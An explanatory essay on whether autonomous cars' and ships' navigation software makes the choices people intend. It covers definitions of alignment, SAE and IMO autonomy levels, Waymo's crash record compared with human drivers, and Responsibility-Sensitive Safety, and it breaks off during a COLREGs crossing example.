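# Whether AI navigation decisions in autonomous ships and cars will align with human goals

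## What it means for a ship or car to navigate as people intend

AI navigation is the use of software to choose where a vehicle goes, how fast it travels and how it responds to others in its way. In cars, this software is part of an automated driving system, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. Such systems already drive robotaxis, which are cars for hire with nobody at the wheel. At sea, companies are testing autonomous ships, which can operate to some degree without human action. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, calls them maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS).

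Autonomous ships and cars make choices that drivers and watch officers used to make, such as whether to slow for someone at the kerb, how much room to leave a fishing boat, and when to overtake. Some of these choices put lives at risk, including those of people who did not choose to share the road or the water with a computer. It therefore matters whether the software picks the manoeuvres people would want.

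### Alignment, and whose wishes count

Researchers call that match "alignment", but they use the word loosely. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found definitions that were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing. Some papers treat alignment as getting a machine's objective function (the formula by which it scores outcomes) to agree with a person's. Others name a broad goal but offer little help in reaching it. McKinlay and colleagues define alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines that has to apply abstract values in many different settings. A simpler definition is enough for a single navigation decision, which is aligned when what it pursues matches what the people concerned intend and value.

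The phrase "intend and value" covers several things that a machine might follow. Philosophers of AI distinguish chiefly between instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, which can differ even in a single overtaking manoeuvre.

Suppose a woman in an automated car is late for a train and tells the car to get to the station as fast as the law allows. On a two-lane country road, the car comes up behind a cyclist doing 20 km/h. The road bends ahead and widens after half a kilometre. Staying behind the cyclist until the road widens would take a little over a minute longer than driving the same stretch at 80 km/h.

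Her instruction, read literally, favours passing now, as close to the cyclist as the law permits. Her intention was to catch the train, and she took it for granted that the car would not brush past anyone on the way. Her preferences, if the software infers them from her behaviour, could be a worse guide than her instruction or her intention, because she may squeeze past cyclists most mornings when she drives herself. She might prefer something else if she knew that another train leaves ten minutes later, and some philosophers would have the machine follow these better-informed preferences, though somebody would have to guess at them. Her interests include arriving alive, however she feels about the train just now. None of this gives any weight to the cyclist, who takes on extra risk and gains nothing from it. That requires values, meaning a view about what the car ought to do, all things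 considered, and whether saving one person a minute can justify a small added danger to another.

On most miles, all of these standards lead to the same manoeuvre, which is probably why people get by with talk of "what the passenger wants". They differ when a manoeuvre moves risk or delay from one person to another, as overtaking, yielding and leaving a narrow channel to someone else all do. Values look like the right standard for those cases, but reasonable people disagree about them, so somebody has to decide which principles go into the machine, by a procedure that both the cyclist and the passenger could accept as fair. The modest aim is for the machine to stay within some plausible scheme of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes, while the ambitious aim is for it to follow the best scheme there is. Arguments about cars and ships mostly concern the modest aim, and even that is hard to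 check.

### From sensing to steering

Checking whether a vehicle navigates as people intend requires knowing roughly how its software chooses a manoeuvre. Engineers usually divide the work into four stages. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and other sensors into a description of the surroundings, such as a cyclist 40 metres ahead moving at 20 km/h. Prediction estimates what each road user will do next, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. Planning chooses a path and a speed, commonly by generating many candidates and scoring them for collision risk, delay, comfort and legality. Control then carries out the plan by operating the steering, throttle and brakes, or a ship's rudder and engines.

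The division at sea is much the same. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) defines a control action as acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or implementing an action. It defines situational awareness as perceiving the surroundings, understanding what they mean and projecting their future status, which covers what road engineers would call perception and prediction.

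In a modular system, each stage is a separate program that passes the next one output that an engineer can read. If the car cuts off a cyclist, the engineer can check the log for the cyclist in the list of detected objects, the predicted path, and the score the planner gave to waiting. But every hand-over loses information. For example, a list of positions and speeds may leave out a cyclist's glance over the shoulder.

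An end-to-end learned system replaces the chain with one large neural network, which engineers train on recorded or simulated driving to map sensor readings directly to a path or a steering command. A mapping from what a system observes to what it does is called a policy. This policy may pick up on the glance, because nobody decided beforehand what to leave out. But it may contain no line of code or number that represents how much a minute of delay matters, since any trade-off the network makes is spread across its internal parameters. Many designs combine the two approaches, with learned components inside a modular system or a hand-written safety check after a learned planner.

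### Design conditions, levels and degrees

No current system works everywhere. Each is designed for a set of conditions, such as certain roads or waters, weather and speeds, called its operational design domain (ODD). Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives as examples a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for one neighbourhood in good weather. In the maritime code, IMO uses the term for individual systems on board and "operational envelope" for the capabilities and limits of the whole ship. One system can therefore leave its ODD while the ship stays within its envelope, which IMO calls a degraded state. If the ship cannot stay within its envelope, it enters a fallback state that its designers defined in advance.

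A claim that a system drives as people intend means little without its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to operate. If a car drives well on dry streets in Phoenix, that is weak evidence that it will drive well in snow.

The ODD covers where a system works, but not how much it leaves to a person. For cars, the usual scale for that comes from SAE, a standards body for vehicle engineers. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) has six levels, from no automation at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any time, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* explains. From Level 3 upwards, the automated driving system performs the whole driving task while it is on. Just Auto's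 *SAE levels of driving automation*, which reproduces an older wording, explains that a Level 3 system relies on the human to respond to a request to intervene, whereas a Level 4 system must handle the situation even if the human does not respond. A Level 5 system is not limited to particular conditions and can drive in any that a human driver could manage. The robotaxis of Waymo, the Alphabet company that dominates the American market, are Level 4. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes them as operating without a human driver either in the vehicle or remotely.

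Two cautions in SAE's document matter for arguments about blame. A level describes the feature in use, so the same car can operate at Level 2 on one road and Level 4 on another. It also describes the role the design expects each party to play, regardless of what they actually do. Someone who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver.

For ships, IMO (2018) endorsed preliminary definitions of four degrees of autonomy to help work out how its existing treaties might apply. At degree one, seafarers on board run the ship with automated processes and decision support. At degree two, someone elsewhere controls the ship, but seafarers aboard can take over. At degree three, the ship is still controlled remotely, with no seafarers aboard. At degree four, the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself. *Autonomous Ships*,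 published by the shipping association BIMCO, warns that the list is not a hierarchy and that a ship may use several degrees during one voyage.

The degrees combine two separate things, who decides and where the people are. A degree-three ship has nobody aboard, but a person ashore may be choosing every change of course, in which case the software's values hardly affect its course. Perhaps that is one reason the scale is used less now. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Adopts First-Ever Global Rules for Autonomous Ships*, reports that the new code defines four levels of autonomy, but the code's chapter of definitions instead lists "modes of operation", which are autonomous or remotely operated, with or without persons on board.

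### One bad outcome, four causes

Suppose a Level 4 car approaches a crossing without traffic lights at dusk. A man is waiting at the kerb to cross. The car drives through without slowing, and he crosses safely after it has gone. But the car should have yielded, and there are at least four explanations for why it did not.

The perception software may have missed him because a parked van hid half his body and the software classified the other half as part of a signpost.

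The software may instead have detected the man but wrongly predicted what he would do. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the planner chooses the action with the lower expected penalty. Yielding has a penalty of 6 points, one for each second of delay. Driving on has an expected penalty of *p* × *C*, where *p* is the probability that the man wants to cross and *C* is the penalty for cutting off somebody who does. If *C* is 20 and the software correctly puts *p* at 0.6, driving on has an expected penalty of 12 points, so the car yields. But the man was looking down at his phone, and the software put *p* at 0.1. That lowers the expected penalty to 2 points, so the car drives on.

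A third possibility is that perception and prediction were both fine but the planner gave too much weight to progress. If *p* stays at 0.6 and *C* is 5, the penalty for driving on is 3 points, less than the penalty for the delay, so the car again drives on.

Or the fault may lie in a rule. The programmers wrote that the car must yield to any pedestrian on the crossing, but the man was at the kerb, and the software applied the rule as written.

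One way to sort these failures is to imagine giving the car a perfect picture of the scene, with the man's position and his wish to cross both certain. If the problem was a missed detection or a bad forecast, the car now yields. If the planner overweighted progress, the car still drives on, because with *p* at 1 and *C* at 5, cutting him off carries a penalty of 5 points and waiting carries a penalty of 6. The badly written rule also still fails. Only the overweighted progress and the bad rule are failures of alignment in the narrow sense, because in both the car was pursuing something other than what people intended. Missing the man or misjudging him is a failure of competence.

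This border is less clear than it looks in the example. Somebody has to choose how confident the perception software must be before the car brakes. If the threshold is too low, the car brakes for shadows and drivers behind run into it, but if it is too high, the car fails to brake for people in dark coats. Setting the threshold is a judgement about whose risk counts, even if it appears in the code as an ordinary engineering parameter.

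The man at the kerb has little reason to care which of the four explanations is correct. He expected cars to stop for him and this one did not. The company also chose to put the car on his street with whatever weaknesses it had, so it seems fair for the public to count all four as the car failing to do what people intend. Both usages are defensible, but it is a mistake to present evidence for one as evidence for the other. A fall in crashes, for example, may come entirely from better sensors, in which case it is not evidence of how the planner weighs a pedestrian's safety or convenience against a passenger's time.

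Outsiders usually cannot tell which explanation is right, because all four produce the same behaviour. Waymo publishes more than most companies, but its public safety data only sort crashes by outcome (any injury, an airbag deployment, a serious injury or worse) and by type, such as pedestrian, cyclist or intersection, not by what went wrong inside the software. The man at the kerb would not appear in the data, since the car never touched him. With a modular system, the company's engineers can replay the log, correct the prediction and see whether the car then yields. With an end-to-end network, even they may only be able to run variations of the scene and guess the cause from how the car responds. McKinlay and colleagues note more generally that the opacity of many AI systems makes it hard to determine what influence values have on them.

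### Road and sea

The same four explanations could account for a ship that fails to keep clear of a fishing boat. Road and sea differ in many other ways, including how much time there is to act. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres a second, so if a child steps out 30 metres ahead, it has roughly two seconds to detect the child and stop. Two ships meeting head-on at 15 knots each close at half a nautical mile a minute, so if they detect each other at six nautical miles, they have twelve minutes. But a large loaded ship can need kilometres to stop, and it responds slowly to the rudder. Hard braking can often make up for a late decision on a city street, but at sea most of the decision has to be made early, while the other vessel's plans are still unclear, and the manoeuvre has to be large enough for the other crew to notice. The longer interval also gives a human supervisor some chance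 to step in, which the car's supervisor would not have in two seconds.

A car may share a city block with dozens of road users, many of whom follow the rules only approximately, while a ship in open ocean may meet nobody for hours. Straits and harbour approaches, however, are crowded and full of small craft.

Ships' officers can call each other by radio, and ships carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts a vessel's identity, position and movement. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), ships should be able to use a faster, authenticated alternative from 2028, partly because AIS is open to false signals. Many small boats carry neither radio nor AIS. Drivers and pedestrians have to rely on indicators, horns, gestures and eye contact, and eye contact is impossible when the driver's seat is empty.

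The largest gap in the evidence for judging alignment is in operating data. Waymo counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, across five metropolitan areas. Its business has kept growing since. UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that Waymo operates in 15 markets and that earlier in the year it provided more than 500,000 paid rides a week. It also lists Tesla, Zoox and Motional as expanding rivals. In California, Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to the regulator's figures reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars in October, with 8,000 planned by the end of the year, but takes those numbers from a Semafor report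 that relies on unnamed sources.

Nothing comparable exists at sea. In May 2026 IMO described the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships as "currently limited", with a growing number in successful trials. Schuler adds that the trials are mostly on shorter routes between ports. Predictions of how an autonomous ship will behave near a fishing boat in fog therefore rely on simulation and a few voyages, while there are at least statistics on how robotaxis behave near cyclists.

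People who accept all of this still disagree about how to align a navigating machine and how to tell whether it is aligned. Some would go by the crash record and call a system aligned enough if it hurts fewer people than human drivers or mariners do. Others rely on written traffic and collision rules, which already state much of what road users and seafarers expect of one another. Many engineers hope to write an objective that correctly weights safety, delay and courtesy, and let the software optimise it. Others doubt that anyone can write such an objective and would have machines learn from human judgement instead. Some hold that people must keep control, because somebody has to be able to intervene and to answer for what the machine does. Still others think that some misalignment is unavoidable and that the main task is to decide how much of it is acceptable, and to whom.

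## The view that fewer crashes show success

Most taxi passengers would give up speed, comfort and much else to arrive unhurt, and pedestrians most want the taxi not to hit them. If so, a system that injures fewer people than human drivers do already serves the goal they rank first. How its software represents a pedestrian, or how many points it assigns to a minute of delay, is then a matter for engineers, since passengers never knew what human drivers were thinking either.

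People who hold this view often complain of a double standard. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, objects in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the record of human drivers. Waymo also argues against waiting, citing a model by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which deploying a system slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for a much safer one. These arguments depend on robotaxis actually hurting fewer people than human drivers do.

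### An independent count

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, and found that Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

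That figure took a lot of manual work to produce, because companies and human drivers report different things. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes since 2021. Until a change in 2025, a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot counted as a crash. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), human drivers don't report around half of all crashes and a third of those that injure someone.

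Teoh and colleagues therefore discarded duplicate reports and incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation switched off. They then read the company's account of each remaining crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. A deployed airbag was enough for a crash to count, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene was not. Across all operators, 22% of 736 crashes met this standard.

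Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, who drove about 222 billion miles in the same places and years. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable. The result does not extend to freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use in those years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen on freeways.

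IIHS did the judging, but Waymo supplied the mileage and the crash descriptions, which may favor the company. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to read crash descriptions from all operators and decide which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the contact points recorded on the federal form showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle, but the model agreed in only 7 of them. Human readers may be less swayed by a company's framing, but they work from the same text.

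### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a larger and more recent comparison, which covers its driverless miles up to June 2026. It uses the same federal reports but focuses on crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag, which leaves less to judgement. It calculates the human crash rate from police records and mileage in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most.

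| Comparison | Driverless miles | What counts | Human benchmark | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | about 50 million | crashes a reasonable person would report | police-reported crashes, same areas and years | 68% (60–76%) |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | any reported injury | police-reported crashes, raised for underreporting | 82% (79–85%) |
| Waymo | 271.3 million | airbag deployed in any vehicle | police-reported crashes, not raised | 82% (77–85%) |
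| Waymo | 271.3 million | serious injury or death | police-reported crashes, not raised | 95% (85–99%) |

The intervals are calculated from the published counts and rates. They cover only chance variation and assume that crashes happen independently at a steady rate. They also treat the human benchmark rate as exact, though error in that rate could easily matter more than chance.

Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and in three crashes with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had about 58. The estimate of 1,024 depends on an assumption that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes, which raises the human rate. Without that assumption, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

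Journals have reviewed the method but not the latest numbers. Kusano and colleagues, whose studies are among Waymo's own safety publications, found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports 85% fewer suspected serious injuries over 56.7 million miles. The reduction in injury crashes has barely changed since the first study, while the mileage has grown nearly fortyfold, so the early result was probably not luck.

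A study by Swiss Re, a reinsurer that worked with Waymo, uses liability claims instead of police reports. Waymo reports that over 25 million miles, its cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers generally.

### Better than which drivers?

Some critics think the comparison overstates the software's safety. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that Waymo's new, sensor-laden cars are compared with a human fleet that includes many old cars and distracted drivers, so the results may mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. The Swiss Re study partly answers this objection, since the reductions in claims were still 86% and 90% against cars of model years 2018 to 2021. Those newer cars had fewer claims than the overall population, but the difference was far too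 small to account for Waymo's results.

The objection about drivers is stronger, because the human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. That average is of little use to someone choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver. Waymo tests its software against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, but says it cannot easily turn the results into a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. The evidence is therefore good that replacing the average driver with a Waymo reduces injuries, but weaker that a Waymo is safer than a careful professional.

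A robotaxi on its way to pick up a passenger has nobody inside to hurt, which lowers its injury rate without making its driving safer. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes serious enough to compare, against 66% of comparable human crashes. When the driverless car had a passenger aboard, the figure was 44%. Empty cars thus explained about 42% of the gap, although trips with passengers may also differ in route and speed.

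Waymo replies that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes with a deployed airbag are down by the same 82%. Counting empty cars probably exaggerates how much safer passengers are, but Waymo seems right that it cannot explain why crashes violent enough to set off an airbag are so much rarer.

### The other operators

Almost all the evidence above concerns Waymo. Teoh and colleagues also found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, 10 involving Zoox and 10 involving other companies, but could not calculate rates because those companies do not publish their mileage. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that Tesla's robotaxis had more accidents than human drivers during their rollout in Austin. Waymo's results are not evidence that other companies' software is safe, so the claim that robotaxis are safer than people applies only to Waymo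 until other companies publish their data.

Crash counts that ignore miles driven can also make a company look less safe than it is. Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 automated-vehicle crashes that California had recorded in 2026 by 19 November, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), but it also runs by far the most robotaxis there.

Because mileage data were missing, Jang compared the mix of crashes instead of their frequency. The share of crashes in which one car turns across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was also much smaller. Each rear-end crash has one car that strikes and one that is struck, so human drivers as a whole strike as often as they are struck. Automated cars struck another car only 0.12 times for every time they were struck (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). Without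 the dominant operator, the ratio was 0.14, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.45. These results show that automated cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers, but not whether Zoox or Tesla crashes more often than people do.

### Too few miles to count deaths

Deaths matter most, but they are so rare that their rate is the hardest to measure. If fatal crashes happen at random at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the probability of seeing none in *N* miles is e^(−*rN*). This probability falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3, so after *N* miles without a fatal crash, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/*N*.

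About 1.09 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To bring the upper bound down to that rate, a fleet must drive 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million), or about 275 million miles, without a death. Waymo had driven almost that far by the end of June and, at the two million miles a week that Infobae reports, would have passed that distance in July.

But Waymo's cars had been involved in three fatal collisions by late August 2026, and investigators considered none of them Waymo's fault, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. NBC Bay Area reported that in San Francisco in January 2025, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, killing a passenger in another car. In the second collision, a human driver hit an empty Waymo from behind as it slowed to turn into a parking lot. In Dallas in August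 2026, a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

A like-for-like comparison has to include these three deaths, even though Waymo caused none of them, because the human rate of 1.09 includes every death regardless of fault. With three deaths, the upper bound rises from 3/*N* to about 7.8/*N*. For the roughly 290 million miles driven by the end of August, the bound is 2.7 deaths per 100 million miles, about two and a half times the human rate.

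Even this comparison is rough, and probably unfair to Waymo. The national rate divides a death in a two-car collision by the miles of both cars, whereas this comparison counts the whole death against Waymo and leaves out the other car's miles. The national rate also covers freeways and country roads, and Waymo's mileage comes from five areas that don't include Dallas.

Waymo was at fault for no deaths in 271.3 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 1.1 at-fault deaths per 100 million miles. The human rate would then also have to exclude blameless drivers. If that halved the human rate, Waymo would need 550 million miles without an at-fault death to show that its own rate was lower.

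Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare fatalities. The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but nobody has demonstrated one. The miles also come from many versions of the software, which Waymo pools because splitting them would leave too few crashes in each group to analyse. It is therefore uncertain how well the record of the 2022 software predicts the safety of the version on the road today. A new operator would have much weaker evidence, since 10 million miles without a death rules out only rates above 30 deaths per 100 million miles, about 27 times the human rate.

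### What a crash rate leaves out

If all the reductions are real, Waymo's cars hurt fewer people than the drivers they replace, which is a large part of what people want from them. But this would not show that the cars make the choices people want in general, because crash data leave out a good deal of driving.

Injuries from sudden braking are the most awkward omission, because they are the kind of harm that matters on the outcomes view. In September 2026 TechCrunch reported, based on workplace-injury records, that Waymo's and Zoox's cars had caused dozens of injuries to the companies' test drivers the year before. According to Engadget's summary, the drivers suffered sprains and whiplash, most commonly because the car braked suddenly, often for debris that was not there. Waymo's comparison would miss a passenger hurt in the same way, because it counts only crashes in which something touched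 the car. However, we cannot calculate an injury rate without knowing the mileage, and these cars were still in training.

Braking can also move risk to the people behind. In Denver in August 2026, an empty Waymo stopped at an unmarked crossing, and a driver ran into the car in front of him and pushed it into the Waymo. Westword reported that both drivers said the Waymo had stopped for no reason, while the company said it was yielding to a pedestrian waiting to cross. State law required it to yield, and police cited the driver at the back for following too closely. The Waymo seems to have done what a person waiting to cross would want, but its stop put the people behind it at risk.

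Waymos are rear-ended less often than other cars, which suggests that this does not happen a lot. Teoh and colleagues found that their rate of being rear-ended was 40% lower than that of human drivers, but their rate of running into the car ahead was 91% lower. Waymo's own figures show a 48% reduction in injury crashes between a leading and a following car, compared with 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections. Part of that difference is unavoidable, since no software can stop the driver behind from looking at his phone. Some of it may come from the way Waymos brake, but the totals don't show how much each factor contributes.

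Other failures hurt nobody and do not appear in the crash figures. A car can pass within inches of a cyclist or block an ambulance for three minutes. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses with their stop signs out. A car that does this counts as safe whenever no child steps out. In Wuhan, a malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the middle of the road.

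Averages also don't show who bears the risk. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a nine-year-old who was crossing in a school zone in Santa Monica, according to a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car was empty, so the child was the only person at risk. Waymo has had fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists than the benchmark predicts, with 7 rather than 93 for pedestrians. But its dashboard does not separate children from adults or show how people in wheelchairs fare. A fleet could be safer for pedestrians in general and still be worse than human drivers at noticing some of them.

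A strange, repeatable error can go unnoticed in the same way. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* describes a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, that stopped on the foot of a teenager who was getting out, and stayed there. If a fault like this had injured one person every 30 million miles, it would have added nine crashes to Waymo's 183 and moved the headline reduction from 82% to 81%. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Infobae that aggregate dashboards can work as public relations that plays down such edge cases. The dashboard is more useful than that suggests, but he is right that nobody would find this fault by watching it.

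### The same gaps in the human record

Defenders of the outcomes view can fairly reply that human crash statistics omit all of this too. Police files don't record near misses or ambulances stuck behind a double-parked van. If a driver swerves and two other cars collide while avoiding him, the records generally leave his car out, just as Waymo's comparison would. Human drivers also speed, whereas Waymo designs its software to keep to the limit. If someone counted every illegal or inconsiderate act on both sides, human drivers might well have the worse record. The crash rate's omissions therefore don't show that robotaxis drive worse than people.

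The crash rate is a poor stand-in for everything else people want from driving software. It works tolerably well for human drivers, because their harmless lapses and their harmful ones tend to have the same causes. Someone who drives past a stopped school bus is probably careless or drunk, and is likely to hit something eventually. Software can be very good at avoiding collisions and still be unable to interpret a school bus's stop sign. Its errors are also shared by every car that runs the same code, unlike one person's bad driving.

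California's Department of Motor Vehicles evidently did not consider a low injury rate sufficient evidence of success. In late 2026 it barred Waymo from the state's freeways after the company's cars drove into closed roadworks. Waymo said these encounters involved no injuries or collisions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

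## The view that traffic and collision rules are enough

Some people would judge all automated navigation by how the vehicle behaves, as California judged Waymo's freeway driving. They think a machine does what people intend if it follows the rules of the road or the sea.

Traffic and collision rules are the closest thing to a written agreement about who must wait for whom. Legislatures, courts and IMO's member states have worked on them for decades, so an engineer who follows them doesn't have to decide alone how to weigh a cyclist's safety against a passenger's time. Outsiders can also check whether a car follows the rules. Anyone with a video can tell whether it ran a red light, though not whether it drove past a man at the kerb because of a missed detection or a bad weighting. Rules also let strangers predict one another. A driver goes through a green light at 50 km/h because she expects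 the cross traffic to stop, which is sensible only while nearly all drivers and autonomous cars do.

Many rules are not in a form that software can use. A human driver can interpret an instruction to keep a safe distance, but a planner needs a specific distance in metres. Anyone who thinks the rules are enough must therefore first define them precisely.

### A safe distance in metres

The best-known attempt for roads is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye, a maker of driving technology, and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They doubted that crash records could show that a car was safe enough. They assumed that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer than human drivers, with one death per billion hours of driving. Demonstrating that rate would take about 30 billion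 miles, more than a hundred times what Waymo has driven, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. The thousandfold target is a guess, and their figure for human drivers is about three times the American death rate, but correcting that figure would increase the mileage needed.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a method for proving that a car's decisions cannot cause a crash. Nobody could prove that a car will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if the car beside it swerves. RSS turns the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, into five rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or take the right of way when others have not given it. It must also be careful where its view is limited, and avoid any crash that it can avoid without causing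 another.

The rule about hitting a car from behind shows how the method works. Suppose one car follows another on a single-lane road. In the worst case, the leading car brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The follower takes a moment to respond and may even be speeding up during that moment. Then it brakes too, perhaps less hard than the leader. The minimum safe gap is the distance the follower covers before stopping, minus the distance the leader covers:

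*d* = *v*ρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*B*)

Here *v* is the follower's speed, *u* is the leader's speed, and ρ is the follower's response time. The follower may accelerate at a rate of up to *a* during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The leader is expected to brake at a rate of at most *B*. The first two terms give the distance the follower travels before it responds, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the leader's braking distance. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

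Once the gap falls below *d*, the follower may accelerate by no more than *a* for ρ seconds, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a follower that always obeys this rule never hits the leader. No crash can happen while the gap is safe. When the gap becomes unsafe, the required response either makes it safe again or stops the follower in time, and the same argument then applies again. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked proof of the same result for movement along the lane. The work used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion, and a method of turning the model into code that preserves the proof.

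In heavier traffic, the car calculates its response to each vehicle separately and follows the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works only because RSS omits some duties, such as speeding up for a car approaching fast from behind, which could conflict with braking for the car in front. A driver being tailgated therefore has no duty to the tailgater under RSS. In the Denver crash, where an empty Waymo stopped for a pedestrian and a car was pushed into it, RSS would hold the driver at the back responsible, as the police did.

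### Choosing how hard to brake

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². If the follower promises to brake at no less than 4 m/s², the safe gap is

10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres.

If it promises 6 m/s², the third term falls to 36.75 and the safe gap is 22.0 metres.

The proof covers both distances if the car can brake as hard as the developer assumed. Suppose the developer assumed 6 m/s², and the car is following at 22 metres on a road so wet that it can manage only 4. If the leader brakes at 8, the follower hits it at about 12 m/s, or 44 km/h. Assuming 4 would have prevented this crash, but it would also nearly double the gap on dry days. If cars are 4.5 metres long, the wider gap would reduce a lane's capacity from about 2,700 cars an hour to 1,600, and human drivers would probably keep cutting into the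 gaps.

The formula cannot determine how much delay to accept for protection against a slippery road, or what value *B* should have. If the leader brakes harder than *B*, the proof no longer holds. A developer could rule that out by making *B* infinite, but the car would then treat every vehicle ahead as if it were already standing still, and with *b* at 4 the gap would grow to 65 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this and want regulators to set the values, with different ones for ice or rain. The line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving raises a similar issue. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in a logic of obligation and permission, treats that line as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

 

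If a regulator set *b*, the trade-off would at least be a public number that anyone could dispute, whereas nobody can read it off an end-to-end network. But somebody still has to make the trade-off, and traffic law had not done so. The proof also covers only planning, so it doesn't protect a car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead. And it concerns blame more than harm. If speeding drivers hit an RSS car from both sides, its passengers are hurt even though the car is not at fault.

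### One crossing encounter

At sea the main rules are the COLREGs, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions. Rules 13 to 17 cover most meetings between two ships under power. Suppose ship A is heading north at 12 knots in open water. Ship B is four nautical miles north and four miles east of A, heading west at the same speed. If neither changes course or speed, they will collide in 20 minutes.

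A's officer takes a compass bearing of B and finds it to the north-east. Ten minutes later B is much closer but still to the north-east. Under Rule 7, a bearing that does not appreciably change means there is a risk of collision.

The officer then has to work out the type of encounter. If A were coming up on B from more than 22.5 degrees behind B's beam (the line straight out from its side), A would be overtaking and would have to keep clear under Rule 13. If the ships were meeting bow to bow, Rule 14 would require both to turn to starboard (right). Neither applies, so the ships are crossing. Rule 15, quoted in Jackson's *The Application of the Collision Regulations* (2022), requires the ship that has the other on its starboard side to keep out of the way, so A is the give-way vessel. A should also avoid crossing ahead of B if it can, so it would normally turn to starboard and pass behind.

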